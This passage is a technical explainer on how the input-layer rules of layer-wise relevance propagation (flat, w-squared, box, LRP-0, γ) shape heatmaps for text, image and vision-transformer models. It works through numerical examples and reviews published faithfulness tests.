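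Some transformers add a vector to each embedding to mark the word's position. Bakish and colleagues treat this vector as a second input and use LRP-ε to divide relevance between it and the embedding. If a coordinate is the sum of 0.3 from the position and 0.1 from the word, the position receives 75% of the coordinate's relevance. The w-squared and flat rules would always give the position half, because both parts enter the sum with a weight of one. The total relevance of word and position is the same under every conservative rule, but a heatmap that leaves out the position's part would depend on the rule. Many newer models, such as Llama, encode position inside the attention step, so their embeddings don't need this division.

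### Filters that span several words

The input rule does affect word scores in a text convolution, where each filter reads several neighbouring words at once. Take a filter that spans three words, with two coordinates per word and no bias, applied to "the terrible plot":

| | the | terrible | plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.2, 0.1) | (1, −0.5) | (0.4, 0.3) |
| Weights | (1, 0) | (2, −1) | (0, 1) |
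| Contribution | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

The activation is 3. If the relevance is also 3, the words receive:

| Rule | the | terrible | plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 0.30 |
| w-squared | 0.43 | 2.14 | 0.43 |
| Flat | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The flat rule gives "the" as much relevance as "terrible". The w-squared rule gives "terrible" more relevance, but only because it is in the middle, where the weights are largest. If the filter also responds to "easily the worst", the w-squared rule gives "the" 71% of the relevance. Only the values of an embedding identify the word, so a rule that ignores them can't show which word caused the activation.

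Overlapping filter positions blur the flat rule's scores, as they do in images. If each of the three positions that include "terrible" has a relevance of 3 and the others have none, the five words of "saw the terrible plot unfold" receive 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. "Terrible" still scores highest, but "the" gets two thirds as much.

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) were the first to apply LRP to text, using a network of this kind, in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*. The network sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics. Its 800 filters each read two consecutive words, with 300 coordinates per word, and the next layer keeps only each filter's strongest response. All of a filter's relevance therefore goes to one pair of words, and the flat rule would split it equally between them. The researchers used LRP-ε in every layer, including the first, because they held that an input's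 relevance should be proportional to its contribution in the forward pass.

They tested the word scores by deleting words, starting with the most relevant, and measuring how quickly the classifier's accuracy fell. It fell faster with LRP than with scores based on squared gradients. They deleted each word by setting its embedding to zero, which is also the reference point of LRP-0. In the example above, zeroing "terrible" lowers the filter's sum by 2.5, exactly the word's relevance under LRP-0. The test therefore supports LRP over gradients but can't show that zero is the right reference.

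The choice of zero is as arbitrary for word embeddings as it is for pixels. Adding 1 to the first coordinate of every embedding, with a bias of −3 to compensate, changes LRP-0's scores for the three words to 0.6, 2.25 and 0.15. Measuring every embedding relative to the average word vector would remove the dependence on the choice of zero, because the average would shift by the same amount.

The same group's *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) links LRP-ε to the flat rule. Their version of LRP-ε adds the whole stabiliser to the denominator and an equal part of it to each input's contribution, so relevance spreads more evenly as ε grows. In the example, "the" receives 0.203 with the usual ε of 0.01, almost the same as under LRP-0. With ε at 30, the three words receive 0.93, 1.14 and 0.94. Adding ε only to the denominator would instead shrink all three scores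 towards zero.

Some applications use the relevance of individual coordinates, so the input rule matters even if every neuron takes input from only one word. Arras and colleagues multiply each coordinate of a word's embedding by its own relevance and add the results over all words to get a vector that summarises the document. In a two-dimensional plot, these vectors formed clearer topic clusters than vectors built from one score per word. The flat rule would eliminate the difference between the two kinds of vector, because it would give all of a word's coordinates the same relevance.

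A recurrent network takes one word at a time as input, but its neurons also receive a memory of the earlier words, so the equal-totals argument does not apply. If a simple recurrent network's memory is the same size as an embedding, using the flat rule at every step would give the last word half the relevance, the one before it a quarter, and so on, regardless of what the words are. *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization* (2019) applies LRP to a more complex recurrent network and uses LRP-ε for the ordinary layers.

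### Image patches

A vision transformer treats an image much as a language model treats a sentence. *Do We Need Reformer for Vision?* (2025) describes how the transformer cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches, flattens each into a list of pixel values, and turns the list into an embedding with a linear projection. With a common patch size of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-by-224 image has 196 patches, each with 768 colour values.

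Each first-layer neuron takes input from only one patch, so by the equal-totals argument, all conservative rules give a patch the same total relevance. A heatmap with one colour per patch therefore looks the same under all of them. A per-pixel heatmap differs between rules because the rule determines how relevance is distributed within each patch.

The flat rule gives each of a patch's 256 pixels an equal share of the patch's relevance, so the heatmap is made of uniform squares. The squares do not blur into each other because the patches do not overlap. The w-squared rule adds texture inside the squares, but this texture comes from the weights, not the pixel values. The box rule can show what is in the patch. For example, if a neuron has equal positive weights and the patch contains a white line on a black background, the line receives all of the neuron's relevance.

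*An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) explores transformers that treat every pixel as a token. In such a network, the input rule would make no difference to a heatmap summed over colours, because each first-layer neuron would take input from only one pixel.

The box rule needs a modification for patch projections because they normally have no ReLU, so their outputs can be negative, and a negative output can support the prediction. The rule moves the input toward the corner of the box where the neuron's output is lowest, which makes little sense if the output is already negative. With weights $(2, -1, 1)$, limits of −1 and 1, and inputs $(-0.5, 0.5, 0)$, the output is −1.5. The first input contributes −1 and the third contributes nothing, but the box rule gives each of them 40% of the relevance. Swapping the lower and upper limits whenever the output is negative fixes this. The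 shares become 55%, 27% and 18%, the same as for the input with its signs reversed, $(0.5, -0.5, 0)$, whose output is 1.5.

### What recent vision work does at the patch layer

Achtibat and colleagues propagate relevance to the pixels of vision transformers with the γ-rule instead of one of the three input rules. The γ-rule resembles LRP-0 but gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the neuron's output. The parameter γ sets how much extra weight they get. Achtibat and colleagues use 0.25 for the patch projection and 0.05 for the other linear layers outside attention.

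They chose the γ-rule because LRP-ε gave noisy heatmaps for these networks. When they switched an older LRP method for transformers from LRP-ε to the γ-rule, its score in a pixel-removal test on ViT-B-16, a standard vision transformer, rose from 2.53 to 6.06. The switch affected many layers at once, so we can learn little from it about the patch projection. They searched for the best combination of rules among LRP-ε, the z-plus rule, the γ-rule and a related rule with separate positive and negative parts, but did not include the box, w-squared or flat rules.

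Like LRP-0, the γ-rule gives no relevance to a pixel with a normalised value of zero. On the example neuron with inputs $(0.5, -0.5, 0)$, it gives the same result as LRP-0 for any γ, because no contribution is negative.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) uses the γ-rule with γ = 130 for the patch projection of the same network. The printed formula boosts positive weights instead of positive contributions, so negative pixel values cause the same problem as with the z-plus rule. To test the heatmaps, the paper ranks each patch by its most relevant pixel, so the ranking depends on the input rule even if the patch totals do not. For example, a patch with a total relevance of 5 concentrated on one pixel ranks above a patch with a total of 10 spread evenly.

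*HiLRP* (2026) also applies the γ-rule to linear and convolutional layers and notes that setting γ to zero turns the rule into LRP-ε, which is noisy at the pixel level.

Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026), in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, use LRP-ε all the way to the input of Aurora, a transformer that forecasts weather. Its patches contain normalised measurements such as temperature and wind, which have no obvious limits, so the w-squared rule would be a natural candidate for the input layer. Under LRP-ε, any measurement with a normalised value of zero receives no relevance. The stabiliser is also large (0.25), so a neuron with an output of 0.25 passes on only half its relevance. In a test on one storm, masking the most relevant 1% of the input still distorted the forecast 3.3 times as much as random masking. Kasteleyn and Lucic did not compare input rules.

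## Why heatmaps show edges, textures or uniform areas

A row of five pixels is enough to show how the input rules produce different kinds of picture. The row (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), with black at 0 and white at 1, contains a single edge. A filter with weights (−1, 2, −1) and no bias moves along it one pixel at a time. That gives three first-layer neurons, with weighted sums of −1, 1 and 0, so only the middle one fires. It reads pixels 2 to 4. If its relevance is 1, the rules share it out as follows:

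| Rule | Pixel 2 (black) | Pixel 3 (white) | Pixel 4 (white) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Box | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| w-squared | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Flat | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Pixels 1 and 5 receive nothing under any rule, because only inactive neurons read them.

The box rule gives the black pixel a third of the relevance because the neuron would have been less active if that pixel had been brighter. It gives pixel 4 none, because a white pixel under a negative weight already lowers the activation as much as it can. The w-squared rule still gives pixel 4 a sixth of the relevance.

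In a photograph, a vertical edge is this row stacked many times. LRP-0 then produces a strong positive line just inside the white area and a negative line next to it. The box rule produces one line on each side of the edge, with the stronger one on the white side. The detail in both heatmaps depends on the pixel values. The w-squared rule instead reproduces the filter's own profile, a strong line between two weak ones, and the flat rule produces an even band three pixels wide.

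If the edge is reversed, giving the row (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), the middle neuron fires again. The shares become (−1, 2, 0) under LRP-0 and (0, 2/3, 1/3) under the box rule, both mirror images of the earlier shares. The w-squared and flat shares stay the same, so those two heatmaps do not depend on which side is dark.

The rest of the white area stays empty under all four rules. The filter's weights add up to zero, so uniform brightness does not activate it, and an input rule can only distribute relevance that a neuron already has. This is one reason outlines are so common in heatmaps. A filter with weights (1, 1, 1) would also activate inside the white area, and its relevance would fill the interior.

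### Stripes that turn into a uniform area

Fine texture gives a less obvious result. Suppose black and white pixels alternate, and the filter is again (−1, 2, −1). Every neuron centred on a white pixel fires, and every neuron centred on a black one is off. If each active neuron has a relevance of 1, the pixels receive:

| Rule | White pixels | Black pixels |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1 | 0 |
| Box | 1/2 | 1/2 |
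| w-squared | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Flat | 1/3 | 2/3 |

LRP-0 reproduces the stripes. The box rule gives a uniform area because each white pixel gets half the relevance of one neuron, while each black pixel gets a quarter from each of two neurons. The flat rule reverses the stripes because each black pixel feeds two active neurons and each white pixel feeds only one.

LRP-0 gives a clean result here because black is coded as zero. If mid-grey is coded as zero instead, and the weights are adjusted to keep the activations the same, LRP-0 gives 1/2 everywhere, like the box rule.

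### How far an input rule can move relevance

An input rule hands a neuron's relevance only to the pixels that the neuron reads. If the shares are also non-negative and add up to one, this limits how much two heatmaps of the same prediction can differ. Take any region $A$ of the image, such as the area covered by a cat, and write $F_j$ for the receptive field of first-layer neuron $j$. If no first-layer relevance is negative, then

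$$\sum_{j:\,F_j \subseteq A} R_j \;\le\; \sum_{i \in A} R_i \;\le\; \sum_{j:\,F_j \cap A \ne \emptyset} R_j$$

Under any of these rules, a neuron whose receptive field lies entirely inside a region passes all its relevance to pixels there, and one whose field lies entirely outside passes none. The region's total relevance can therefore differ between rules only because of neurons whose fields cross its border.

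Those neurons hardly matter when the object is large and the filters are small. Suppose the object is a square 100 pixels wide, the filters move one pixel at a time, and every filter position has the same relevance. With 3-by-3 filters, 9,604 positions lie inside the square and 10,404 touch it, so one rule can give the object at most 1.08 times as much relevance as another. With 11-by-11 filters, the counts are 8,100 and 12,100, and the ratio can reach 1.49. An eye 10 pixels wide is too small to contain an 11-by-11 field, so in principle one rule could give it the relevance of 400 positions and another could give it none.

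Because VGG-16's first filters are 3 by 3, the input rule changes the fine detail of a heatmap much more than the objects it highlights. Consistent with this, Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that 69.0% of the positive relevance fell inside the object's bounding box both with and without the flat rule at the input.

The limit does not apply to LRP-0 because its shares can be negative. In the five-pixel example, LRP-0 gives pixel 3 twice the neuron's relevance.

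Rules in higher layers can move relevance much further. *A Visual Designer of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation Models* (Huang, Jamonnak and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for trying out combinations of rules. One example uses a photograph of a barn by a lake, with horses in front that VGG-16 classifies as oxen. With the γ-rule in the top layers, the heatmaps for "barn" and "ox" both highlighted the barn and the horses. Switching only the top layers to LRP-0 gave the barn positive relevance for "barn" and negative relevance for "ox", and gave the horses the reverse. A non-negative input rule could not have made this change, because it cannot reverse a sign and a 3-by-3 filter does not reach from the barn to the horses.

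### Two digits and a fully connected layer

The limit disappears when every first-layer neuron takes the whole image as input, as in the first digit experiment by Montavon and colleagues in 2015, which compared the w-squared and box rules on the same network.

Each image contained two digits, one of which was always a distractor from 4 to 9. The researchers trained the network to output 100 if the other digit was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. The limits for the box rule were −0.5, the value for black, and 1.5, the value for white.

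The w-squared and box rules both put most of the relevance on the correct digit, and both produced blurred heatmaps. The w-squared heatmaps did not line up perfectly with the pen strokes, while the box heatmaps covered the complete digit and were well aligned with it.

The formulas suggest why the heatmaps are blurred. Under the w-squared rule, a heatmap here is a weighted sum of 400 fixed patterns, one for each first-layer neuron and each as large as the image. The training data included shifted copies of the digits, so many of these patterns probably cover several positions and styles of handwriting, and none changes to match the strokes of a particular "3". The box rule adjusts each pixel's share of the relevance to the pixel's value, but black pixels can still receive relevance through negative weights. A neuron that responds to the hole in a "0" can therefore put relevance on the empty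 space inside the ring, which would explain some of the remaining blur.

The researchers judged alignment by eye. Their measurements confirmed that both rules conserved relevance and never made it negative. The box rule also spread relevance over more pixels than the methods based on the nearest root. When they repeated the experiment with a two-layer network and the box rule at the pixels, the heatmaps looked much the same. The heatmaps from two methods that do not work layer by layer, squared gradients and a Taylor expansion of the whole network, became noisy and incomplete.

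### Both sides of a volcano's edge, and a grid

Montavon and colleagues also applied the box rule to two large image classifiers, CaffeNet and the deeper GoogleNet, with the z-plus rule in the layers above. For a photograph of a volcano, the heatmap follows the mountain's characteristic outline. A close-up shows relevance on both sides of the edge, and Montavon and colleagues explain that the network needs both sides to detect the edge.

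The five-pixel example supports this explanation, since the box rule gave a third of the relevance to the black side. But the w-squared and flat rules also put relevance on both sides, regardless of the pixel values. Relevance on both sides is therefore informative only if the reader knows which rule produced it.

The close-up also contains a regular grid. Its spacing differs between the two networks because CaffeNet's first filters move four pixels at a time and GoogleNet's move two. With the flat rule, such a grid comes entirely from uneven coverage by the filters. With the box rule, it may also come from repeated filter patterns. Where pixels are close to mid-range, the box rule distributes relevance roughly in proportion to the absolute weights, so a filter produces nearly the same pattern at every position where it has relevance. With the w-squared rule, a filter's pattern is fixed whatever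 the pixel values are.

In the same paper, heatmaps from the older LRP rules suffered less from the grid, for reasons that the researchers left open.

In their later tutorial, Montavon and colleagues recommend a remedy. Shift the image by a few pixels, compute the heatmap, shift the heatmap back, and average the results over a set $\mathcal{T}$ of such shifts:

$$R^\star(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \tau^{-1}\big(R(\tau(x))\big)$$

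Here $\tau$ is one shift and $\tau^{-1}$ reverses it. To see why this works, suppose filters three pixels wide move two pixels at a time, and every first-layer neuron has a relevance of 1. Away from the border, the flat rule gives the pixels

$$\tfrac13,\ \tfrac23,\ \tfrac13,\ \tfrac23,\ \dots$$

After a shift of one pixel and back, the same pixels receive 2/3, 1/3, 2/3, 1/3 and so on. The average is 1/2 everywhere.

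To cancel the grid completely, the shifts must cover every offset within one stride. CaffeNet needs four shifts in each direction, or 16 heatmaps instead of one. The tutorial also suggests the method for networks with noisy first-layer filters.

The relevances in the averaged heatmap add up to the average score of the shifted images, which may differ from the score of the original. Shifts of a few pixels also can't remove irregularities on a larger scale, and in VGG-16 neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart by the last pooling layer.

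### Broad blobs come from many flat layers

A single flat layer with 3-by-3 filters cannot turn the outline of a cat into a smooth patch. Blobs of that size appear when the flat rule runs through many layers, because the receptive field grows with each one. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width as

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i<l} s_i$$

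where $k_l$ is the filter width of layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride of an earlier layer $i$. Each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by all the strides below it.

VGG-16 has five groups of 3-by-3 convolutions, and a pooling layer after each group halves the resolution. Each convolution in the first group adds 2 pixels to the width of the receptive field, and each convolution in the later groups adds 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels respectively. The pooling layers add 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels, which brings the total width to 212 pixels.

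Repeated flat steps concentrate relevance near the centre of this width. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, analysed a stack of convolutions whose weights all equal one, sending a signal from a single output unit back to the input. Apart from a constant factor, this is the same calculation as the repeated flat rule. They showed that after $n$ layers of width $k$ and stride 1, the signal forms roughly a bell curve with a standard deviation of

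$$\sqrt{\frac{n\,(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

*How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) describes the process as diffusion of each pixel's intensity into its neighbourhood.

The spread grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full width grows in proportion to it. In VGG-16 the strides speed up both. If each layer's variance is multiplied by the square of the strides below it, the flat rule gives the following spreads:

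| Flat rule from the pixels up to | Full width in pixels | Standard deviation in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 3 | 0.8 |
| Third convolution | 10 | 2.1 |
| End of third group, before pooling | 40 | 6.3 |
| End of fourth group, before pooling | 92 | 13.1 |
| Last pooling layer | 212 | 27.6 |

The number of flat layers is therefore not comparable across networks. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) lists receptive fields for VGG-16 and for a version of AlexNet, the network on which CaffeNet is modelled. After two convolutional layers, the receptive field is 5 pixels wide in VGG-16 but 47 in AlexNet, where the first filters are large and a pooling layer follows them. Araujo and colleagues calculate that the final receptive field of ResNet-50, a later classifier, is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the usual input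 image. Luo and colleagues find that shortcut connections like those in ResNet concentrate the influence closer to the centre of the receptive field.

This much spreading erases fine outlines. *Richer Convolutional Features for Edge Detection* (2016), which adapts VGG-16 to trace object edges, removes the last pooling layer because it doubles the stride and makes edges harder to locate.

### The same cat at three scales

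The three "tiger cat" heatmaps by Kohlbrenner and colleagues explain the same prediction of the same network, but they go from showing the pattern of the fur to showing the general region of the cat. The first doesn't use the flat rule. The second uses it in three convolutional layers, where it spreads relevance with a standard deviation of about 2 pixels. The third uses it in every convolutional and pooling layer, which increases the standard deviation to about 28 pixels.

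The researchers made the same series for "Bernese mountain dog" and for other pairs, such as a zebra and an elephant, or sunglasses and a tie. For the cat and the dog, all three versions distinguished between the classes and showed negative relevance for evidence against the chosen class.

In the third version, the fully connected layers at the top determine where the blob appears. They assign relevance to a 7 by 7 grid, and the layers below only blur the result. The rule used in those top layers matters a great deal. When Kohlbrenner and colleagues used a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately throughout the network, the heatmaps highlighted much the same areas for either animal.

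The third heatmap has as many pixels as the photograph but only 49 independent values, so it can't show whether the network recognised the cat by its fur, its ears or the outline of its body.

### Reading shape or area into a smooth map

In the series above, the fur pattern and the smooth region explain the same score of the same network. They differ because the researchers used different rules. A smooth heatmap alone therefore does not show that a model relies on an object's shape or the area it covers.

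A smooth patch in a heatmap can even come from a response to texture. Yu and colleagues arranged image patches according to how different layers of VGG-16 represent them. In the first convolution of the fourth group, whose neurons each cover an area 60 pixels wide, patches with similar textures or simple shapes ended up close together. One cluster consisted mainly of animal fur and another of water. If the flat rule starts at this layer, a neuron that responds to fur leaves a soft blob up to 60 pixels wide, without visible hairs. The striped row showed the same effect with a single layer and the box rule, where a detector of thin lines left a uniform area.

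The pixels in a smooth patch may not all matter to the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that some LRP rules can assign relevance to a feature that has no influence on the output. The flat rule does this whenever a weight is zero.

A blob in the middle of a receptive field is weak evidence of learning, because the arrangement of the layers produces this pattern before any training. Luo and colleagues found that even networks with random weights produce a bell-shaped pattern, on average, when a signal travels back from one unit to the input.

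A heatmap with sharp edges can also mislead, by making a relevant area look irrelevant. For example, a network might measure the width of a white bar from the distance between its two sides. If the network's first-layer filters respond only to edges, every input rule leaves the interior of a wide bar empty, even though the output depends on the size of that interior.

Bach and colleagues inferred from their heatmaps that both of their classifiers, a neural network and a Fisher vector model, relied more on hard edges than on texture. Cutlery, for example, counted towards the class "table". The design of the Fisher vector model independently supports this inference, because its descriptors record changes in brightness. But the heatmaps alone aren't enough to tell whether the neural network as a whole relies more on edges or whether the pattern comes from the behaviour of its first filters.

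Fine heatmaps can still reveal details that coarse ones obscure. In a photograph of a dog in the snow, the Fisher vector model responded strongly to black pebbles that looked like eyes. A heatmap with a spread of 28 pixels might have shown only a highlighted patch of snow.

Huang and colleagues conclude that no single combination of rules is best, because someone interested in a dog's eyes and ears needs a different one from someone interested in its body shape. This is reasonable advice for choosing a heatmap's scale, but the scale is then the user's choice, not a finding about the model. To learn whether a classifier depends on fur or on outline, one can change only the fur in one copy of a photograph and only the outline in another, then compare the scores.

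## Testing whether an input rule gives a faithful heatmap

A heatmap is faithful if the pixels it marks as relevant are the ones the network's output depends on. Most published comparisons of LRP change the rules in several layers at once, so they can't show how much of a difference comes from the input rule. A test of the input rule has to keep the rules in all the other layers the same.

### Swapping only the last step

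The relevances $R_j$ of the first-layer neurons do not depend on the input rule, so the test needs only one backward pass per image:

1. Run the pass from the class score down to the first hidden layer and save every $R_j$.
2. Apply each input rule to the saved relevances and add up the results over the colour channels.
3. Compare the heatmaps by their totals, their signs and the share of relevance on the object.
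4. Remove the top-ranked pixels of each heatmap and compare how far the class score falls.

Totals and signs mainly catch programming errors, such as mishandled biases or wrong limits for the box rule.

Removing pixels comes closest to measuring faithfulness. The experimenter replaces the 1% of pixels that the heatmap ranks as most relevant, then the top 2% and so on, and records the class score each time. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, and the same ranking in reverse makes it fall slowly. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) subtracts the area under the fast-falling curve from the area under the slow-falling one, which gives about zero for a random ranking.

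The flat rule is a useful control because its heatmap is just a blurred copy of the saved relevances. If the box rule does no better than the flat rule in the removal test, the test gives no reason to trust the finer detail in the box rule's heatmap. With large strides, the flat rule also gives whole blocks of pixels the same relevance, so the experimenter should break ties at random and repeat the run.

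Input rules may differ only slightly, so it is worth comparing them photograph by photograph instead of by their averages. With 200 photographs, Gibaru and Nyiri could detect a difference of 0.004 between two rules, where the best rules scored 0.431.

### Each way of removing a pixel favours a rule

Removing a pixel means replacing it with something, and the replacement affects which rule wins. Take the example neuron again, with weights $(2, -1, 1)$, inputs $(0.5, -0.5, 0)$ and limits of −1 and 1. Change one pixel at a time and measure the effect on the weighted sum:

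| Change to one pixel | Light pixel | Dark pixel | Grey pixel | Rule with the same proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero: fall in the sum | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | LRP-0 |
| Set it to its worst value: fall in the sum | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | Box |
| Add noise with standard deviation 0.1: mean squared change | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | w-squared |

Each change reproduces one rule exactly, so for this neuron the choice of replacement decides the result. The match is less exact in real networks, because one pixel feeds many neurons and its worst value differs from neuron to neuron. But a test that replaces pixels with the average colour, which normalisation usually maps to zero, still gives LRP-0 an advantage. It is safer to repeat the test with an average colour, a blurred copy of the photograph and random noise, and to trust a ranking only if it holds for all three.

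*Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that a network never trained on damaged images may give them a lower score simply because it handles them badly. Removing scattered single pixels is a particular problem because it creates speckle that edge filters respond to. A fair control removes the same number of random pixels from the same small neighbourhoods, so that both versions contain about the same amount of speckle.

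### Why large patches hide the difference

Many experimenters avoid speckle by removing whole patches. Gibaru and Nyiri blurred patches of 16 by 16 pixels, ranked by total relevance, in photographs that VGG-16 had classified. They applied each rule throughout the network, and the results differed greatly, with 0.053 for LRP-0 and 0.431 for the z-plus rule. If they had changed only the input rule, using patches would have hidden most of the effect.

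An input rule cannot move relevance out of a neuron's receptive field. With VGG-16's 3-by-3 filters, a 16-by-16 patch contains the entire receptive fields of 14 × 14 = 196 filter positions. If every position has a relevance of 1, the flat rule gives the patch a total of 256, and 196 of that, or 77%, is the same under every conservative rule. Along the border, a gain on one side often offsets a loss on another, so the choice of rule hardly changes the ranking of the patches.

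With CaffeNet's 11-by-11 filters, which move four pixels at a time, the fixed part of a 16-by-16 patch is only 25%, if the patches line up with the stride. For a 3-by-3 patch in VGG-16 it is 11%, and for a single pixel it is zero.

In some networks, a patch test can't distinguish between input rules. Gibaru and Nyiri also tested ConvNeXt-Tiny, whose first filters are 4 by 4 pixels and move four pixels at a time. Sixteen complete receptive fields fill each 16-by-16 patch, so the patch has the same total relevance under every conservative input rule. The removal curves would be identical even if the heatmaps looked very different.

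Summing relevance over a patch also cancels values of opposite sign. Half of the relevance in the LRP-0 heatmaps was negative and alternated with positive relevance from pixel to pixel. Gibaru and Nyiri note that the two largely cancelled within patches, which may explain part of the low score. A test of input rules should remove blocks no wider than the first-layer filters, and preferably single pixels.

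### Localisation with and without the flat rule

The closest published experiment to the isolating test is by Kohlbrenner and colleagues, who measured how much relevance falls on the object. For each image they computed

$$\mu = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}}, \qquad \mu_w = \mu \cdot \frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{in}}$ is the positive relevance inside the object's bounding box and $R_{\text{tot}}$ is all the positive relevance in the image. $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{tot}}$ are the areas of the box and the image. If a box covers a quarter of the image and holds 60% of the positive relevance, $\mu$ is 0.6 and $\mu_w$ is 2.4. A uniform heatmap always has a $\mu_w$ of 1. Weighting by size gives small objects more influence on the average, which is useful because a box that fills the image gets the same score for any heatmap.

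The researchers used two collections of photographs with hand-drawn boxes. They tested CaffeNet on about 10,000 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, many of which showed several kinds of object, giving about 15,000 image-class pairs. For VGG-16, they used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, each with one class. The heatmaps always explained the correct class, whether or not the network had predicted it.

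In the fully connected layers they used LRP-0 or LRP-ε, and in the convolutional layers the αβ-rule. This rule shares out positive and negative contributions separately. With α = 1 it uses only the positive ones. With α = 2 it gives the positive contributions twice the neuron's relevance and takes the surplus back from the negative ones. The researchers then ran each setting again with the flat rule in the first layer:

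| Network and data | Setting | $\mu_w$ without the flat rule | $\mu_w$ with the flat rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet, PASCAL VOC | α = 2 | 2.475 | 2.716 |
| CaffeNet, PASCAL VOC | α = 1 | 2.664 | 2.598 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | α = 2 | 1.797 (probably) | 1.902 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | α = 1 | 1.7044 | 1.7043 |

This comparison is uncertain because the March 2020 version of the paper appears to contain a misprint. Two ImageNet rows, with scores of 1.797 and 1.702, are both labelled as the αβ-rule with α = 2 throughout the network. One of them is probably the layered setting without the flat rule, which otherwise has no row. The 1.797 row fits better, because its unweighted share of 69.3% is close to the 69.0% of the layered setting with α = 1. If the correct row is 1.702, the flat rule's gain is 0.200 instead of 0.105. Before quoting this comparison, it is worth checking the labels in the version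 that Kohlbrenner and colleagues published in the IJCNN 2020 proceedings.

With α = 1, the flat rule slightly lowered the score for CaffeNet and left it almost unchanged for VGG-16. Filter size probably explains the difference. An 11-by-11 filter at the edge of a small object spreads some relevance outside the box, while a 3-by-3 filter spreads very little.

The flat rule helped when α = 2, probably because the score counts only positive relevance. Suppose two neurons take input from the same background patch and have relevances of 3 and −3. The flat rule cancels them. The αβ-rule with α = 2 splits the 3 into 6 and −3, and the −3 into −6 and 3. Where these fall on different pixels, positive relevance remains in the background. The gain may therefore come from removing this noise, and the box and w-squared rules might do the same, since they also have no negative shares.

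The rules in the higher layers mattered much more. For CaffeNet with α = 1, replacing the αβ-rule in only the fully connected layers raised the score from 1.486 to 2.664, an increase about 18 times as large as the change from adding the flat rule to the same setting.

### A heatmap can find the object and still be wrong

Localisation measures faithfulness only if the network uses the object. If a classifier recognises horses by a copyright tag, a faithful heatmap would put the relevance on the tag and score badly. A heatmap could also score perfectly without depending on the classifier at all, for example if a program found the horses and coloured them red.

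Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested their assumption that the object affects the class score more than the background does. They covered one or the other with the average colour, and the score fell more when they covered the object. This supports the assumption on average, but they also say that both image collections may contain context that reveals the class, so relevance on the background may be correct for an individual photograph.

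Even when a network uses only the object, a bounding box can't show which pixels inside it matter. An input rule shows this by distributing relevance over a few pixels.

In Gibaru and Nyiri's results, the two measures rank LRP-0 and a new rule they propose in opposite orders. On photographs of cats and dogs, LRP-0 put 73.6% of its absolute relevance on the animal, and the new rule put 64.2% there. In the patch-removal test, which used other photographs, the new rule scored 0.329 and LRP-0 scored 0.053.

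### The theory allows almost any rule

If deep Taylor decomposition singled out one correct root point, there would be less need for tests. It doesn't, and the general formula for a search direction makes this easy to see. To give the inputs of a neuron any shares $s_i$ that add up to one, choose

$$v_i = \frac{s_i}{w_{ij}}$$

For the example neuron, a search that changes only the dark pixel finds the root $(0.5, 1, 0)$ and gives that pixel all the relevance. The z-plus rule's root, $(-0.25, -0.5, 0)$, is also a possible image, but it gives all the relevance to the light pixel.

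Sixt and Landgraf prove a stronger result about the whole network. Deep Taylor decomposition expands the relevance of each layer in terms of the layer below, so it needs the slope of that relevance. Write the relevance of a hidden neuron as

$$R_j = g_j\,(a_j - \tilde{a}_j)$$

where $g_j$ is the slope of the network's output with respect to the neuron's activation $a_j$, and $\tilde{a}_j$ is the root. There are two cases:

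- **The root stays put when the activation changes slightly.** The slope of $R_j$ is then $g_j$, and the root has dropped out. The roots chosen in the hidden layers have no effect on the heatmap, which takes a form similar to gradient times input. Only the root at the input still matters.
- **The root moves with the activation.** The slope becomes $g_j\,(1 - \mathrm{d}\tilde{a}_j/\mathrm{d}a_j)$, and the theory does not restrict the extra term. With $a_j = 2$ and $g_j = 1$, a root fixed at 0 gives a slope of 1. The root function $-4(a_j - 2)$ is also 0 at this activation, but gives a slope of 5. Sixt and Landgraf show that such choices can justify any heatmap whatsoever.

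Practical LRP rules avoid computing these slopes by treating the factor $c_j$ as constant, an approximation that Sixt and Landgraf also criticise. The extra term never arises at the input, because no further expansion follows, so only the free choice of $v$ remains there.

Shapley values are the only way of dividing up a prediction that satisfies four stated axioms. No comparable set of axioms leads to deep Taylor decomposition.

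Gibaru and Nyiri give LRP a different foundation by showing that several standard rules are each the unique solution of an optimisation problem. The problem is to find the conservative flow of relevance that best matches a given reference. The user has to supply this reference, and Gibaru and Nyiri state that their theorem neither selects one nor guarantees a faithful result. Their approach therefore makes the assumed reference explicit but doesn't determine which input rule to use.

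### What the z-plus rule loses before the input

An input rule can only redistribute the relevance that reaches the first layer. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found in *When Explanations Lie* that this relevance may contain almost no information about the class.

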